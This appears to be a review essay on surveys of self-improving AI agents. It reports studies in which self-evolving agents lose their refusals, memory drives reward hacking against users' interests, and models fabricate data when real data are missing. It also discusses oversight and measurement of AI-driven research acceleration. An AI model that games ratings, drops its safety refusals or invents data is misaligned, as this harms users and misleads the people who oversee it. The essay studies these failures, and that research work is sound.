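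Authors tend to leave failed experiments out of their papers too. A corpus of 1,250 papers can therefore show that many methods have worked at least once, but not how often researchers tried something similar and gave up. *Dead Science Walking*, a critique in Chen's corpus, argues that automated researchers will inherit this bias because their models learn from a literature with too many positive results and then use it to propose hypotheses.

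### Chips, money and research staff

Gao and colleagues' formal list of an agent's components leaves out the processors the agent runs on and the people who maintain it. Suppose a company reran A-Evolve-Training with 80 coding agents in each round instead of eight, and ten times the processors. The larger run might find a much better recipe, but its row in a survey's table would be the same.

The omission arises because methods papers describe what others can reproduce, and few readers have a large company's budget. Good experiments also hold the budget fixed, as Weco did with AIDE², so that a higher score reflects the method. This is the right way to compare two methods, but it removes the effect of budget, to which Google attributed Argon's above-trend score.

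The role of human researchers is just as hard to classify. A company that doubled its research staff might improve its models faster even if none of the models improved themselves. METR looked at headcount and training compute because a faster pace alone does not show what caused it.

Money can also create a feedback loop. A better model earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for the chips and staff that produce the next one. This can happen even if AI does none of the technical work, so it is separate from the three feedback loops that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe. Some papers in Chen's corpus deal with resources. Jafari and colleagues, for example, link growth in capability to the build-out of resources and derive conditions under which physical limits would rule out runaway growth. But the survey's grid has no axis for a method's dependence on resources.

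A taxonomy of methods doesn't have to forecast anything. An engineer deciding whether to retrain a model or rewrite its prompts doesn't need an estimate of next year's chip production. Leaving out such estimates is easier to justify in some surveys than in others. Zhou, Hu and colleagues set out to classify coding agents and do so. But Gao and colleagues put artificial superintelligence in their title, and a reader who wants to know how likely it is will need the missing inputs, such as chip production.

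### One system over time, and objectives that go stale

Chen, Wang and Qu acknowledge that their grid leaves some things out. It classifies improvements by what improves, so it cannot follow one system through several kinds of improvement. A coding agent might learn to write better patches, then better tests for them, and finally change how it plans its experiments. It would occupy three cells, just as three unrelated agents would, and the grid would not show that the better tests had made the better planning possible.

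The two axes also leave out whether a system's goal is still the right one. A system in "frame lock-in", which keeps improving at an outdated goal, therefore gets the same classification as one with a useful goal.

Both exclusions reflect the available evidence. Most papers present one method over a short campaign, and the three authors say they know of no measurement in their corpus that could fill a third axis. The useful records would include abandoned directions and rejected hypotheses, which rarely appear in a finished paper. The survey suggests four things that researchers could measure instead:

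- Productive abandonment: the system drops a line of work while its score is still rising, and later results justify the decision.
- Invariant transfer: the system redefines its task but keeps the constraints that still matter.
- Absence-sensitivity: the system treats a missing result as evidence.
- Reframing latency: the amount of evidence the system needs before it gives up an outdated objective.

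A-Evolve-Training turned away from equation puzzles, a partial example of productive abandonment, but the gain that followed was too small to firmly justify the decision. The system also kept doing well in the competition as its objective and replaced only a misleading measure of it.

### Harm from the change itself

A survey can record that a method changed an agent's memory and raised its score without mentioning that the agent also became more willing to write malicious software. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested for such side effects in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" to mean self-evolution that takes an unintended direction and leads to undesirable or harmful results.

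Researchers first tested models that had trained on tasks they generated themselves, including several from Absolute Zero. All of them scored lower on safety tests after this training. Self-generated data can cause such a decline without containing anything explicitly harmful. When the researchers repeated Absolute Zero's training for 200 steps and tested the models every ten steps, safety declined gradually. SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on its failures, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training, but followed the instructions and clicked on the sites afterwards.

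In the memory test, SE-Agent, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model, collected strategies from three rounds of software repair and was then given requests for harmful code. The same test was run on a workflow before and after AFlow had optimised it for ordinary programming problems over 20 iterations. The table also shows the results with a short safety instruction added.

| What changed | Result on harmful requests | Before | After | With a safety instruction |
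|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent's memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| SE-Agent's memory | Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow's workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| AFlow's workflow | Produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

AFlow's final workflow generated three answers and had a model combine them into one, which looked harmless. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which helps with ordinary programming problems. But given a harmful request, it could choose an answer that would carry out an attack over one that only simulated it.

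SE-Agent's drop of 45 percentage points is too large to dismiss as noise, but its cause is less clear. The agent's memory was empty in the first test and held a set of coding strategies in the second. A third test, with unrelated coding text of the same length, would show whether those strategies weakened its refusals or any long passage about coding would have done so.

Memory also produced a form of reward hacking. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback they had received. An agent might see that refunds had earned high ratings. Seven models then answered a new request with this history in their context. On average, 71.8% of the responses pursued a high rating against the interests of the user or the business, compared with none when the models had no memory. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro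 reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Telling the models to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the average to 51.4%.

Because the researchers wrote these histories themselves, the percentages measure how easily a misleading record can sway a model, not how often such records arise in practice. In a more natural test, an agent served simulated customers for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety collapsed shortly after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Each safety check used only ten requests, so it is uncertain how sharp the collapse was. In Xu and colleagues' tests, an apparent loss of refusals disappeared when they used 50 prompts instead of ten.

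Tests found two further problems, both involving tools. In 25 pairs of tasks, agents could create a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered, such as unpacking a file that might overwrite a system's passwords. Across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. There was no earlier score for comparison, so this result doesn't show how much safety fell. The researchers also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most cautious model refused only 7.28% of the time. An explicit instruction to check for safety raised that rate to 69.0%.

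Chen, Wang and Qu cite 2026 research on two further concerns: corruption that persists, amplifies itself and spreads among self-evolving agents, and safety that drifts without an attacker. They also describe SciIntegrity-Bench, which gives AI systems acting as researchers tasks that they can complete only through misconduct, so the right response is to admit failure. Seven leading models failed the test 34.2% of the time, and all seven made up data when the real data were missing. A self-improvement loop that selected for completed research might well make this behaviour more common, though the experiment tested fixed models and so isn't evidence of misevolution.

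Gao and colleagues make safety one of their goals for evaluation, and Fang and colleagues put it first in their Three Laws, but the surveys mostly lack a safety result for each method they classify. AFlow's developers, for example, measured accuracy and cost, so the surveys had no results on refusals to report. The surveys also helped make the experiments by Shao and colleagues possible. Shao and colleagues adapted Gao's formal definition and chose what to test by asking which part of an agent changes. Two of them, Qihan Ren and Dongrui Liu, had co-written Gao's survey.

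### Measurement that outsiders could use

Only 60 of the 1,250 papers in Chen's corpus, or just under 5%, concern theory, limits and safety. The second round of searches lowered this share by adding papers on other subjects. But even if all 60 had been among the 871 papers from the first round, the share in that round would have been less than 7%.

Some of these papers set out conditions for improvement. Tom Schaul, for example, argues that an agent in a closed system can master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough and it has sufficient capacity. Another paper shows that, under its assumptions, a finite number of internal revisions cannot move a system beyond its current class of computation. These results help establish what is possible in principle, but a regulator can't use them to tell whether a particular company's training process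 has exceeded an agreed limit.

Anthropic's essay proposes verification that would make a slowdown of AI development credible. Such verification would require methods for showing that a training loop is not improving itself beyond some threshold. Chen, Wang and Qu find essentially no technical literature on the problem and call it the clearest gap in their survey. They suspect researchers neglect it because neither benchmarks nor product plans reward the work.

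A dispute over one of Anthropic's thresholds shows why the gap matters. As Cotra summarises the company's policy, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when overall capabilities advance twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research. In its August 2026 public risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

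The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In Cotra's reading, Anthropic has now met the condition for dramatic acceleration.

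The measurements are too imprecise to settle whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. METR's alternative analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, which fall on both sides of it. The answer also depends on how one reads the second condition. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.8 times the old one. In that case, Anthropic could be said to have reached the threshold based on the overall pace, but not if only AI's contribution counts.

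Measuring training compute would be simpler, and some regulatory approaches rely on it. According to an analysis in Chen's corpus, this measure becomes less informative as companies use more of their computing to run models. If a company runs models to generate data or experiments for its next model, outsiders will find this use especially hard to detect. Inspectors would need access to internal records, as METR had, and enough independent judgement to interpret them. The Sico Team's evidence suggests that such judgement can weaken in people who rely on AI.
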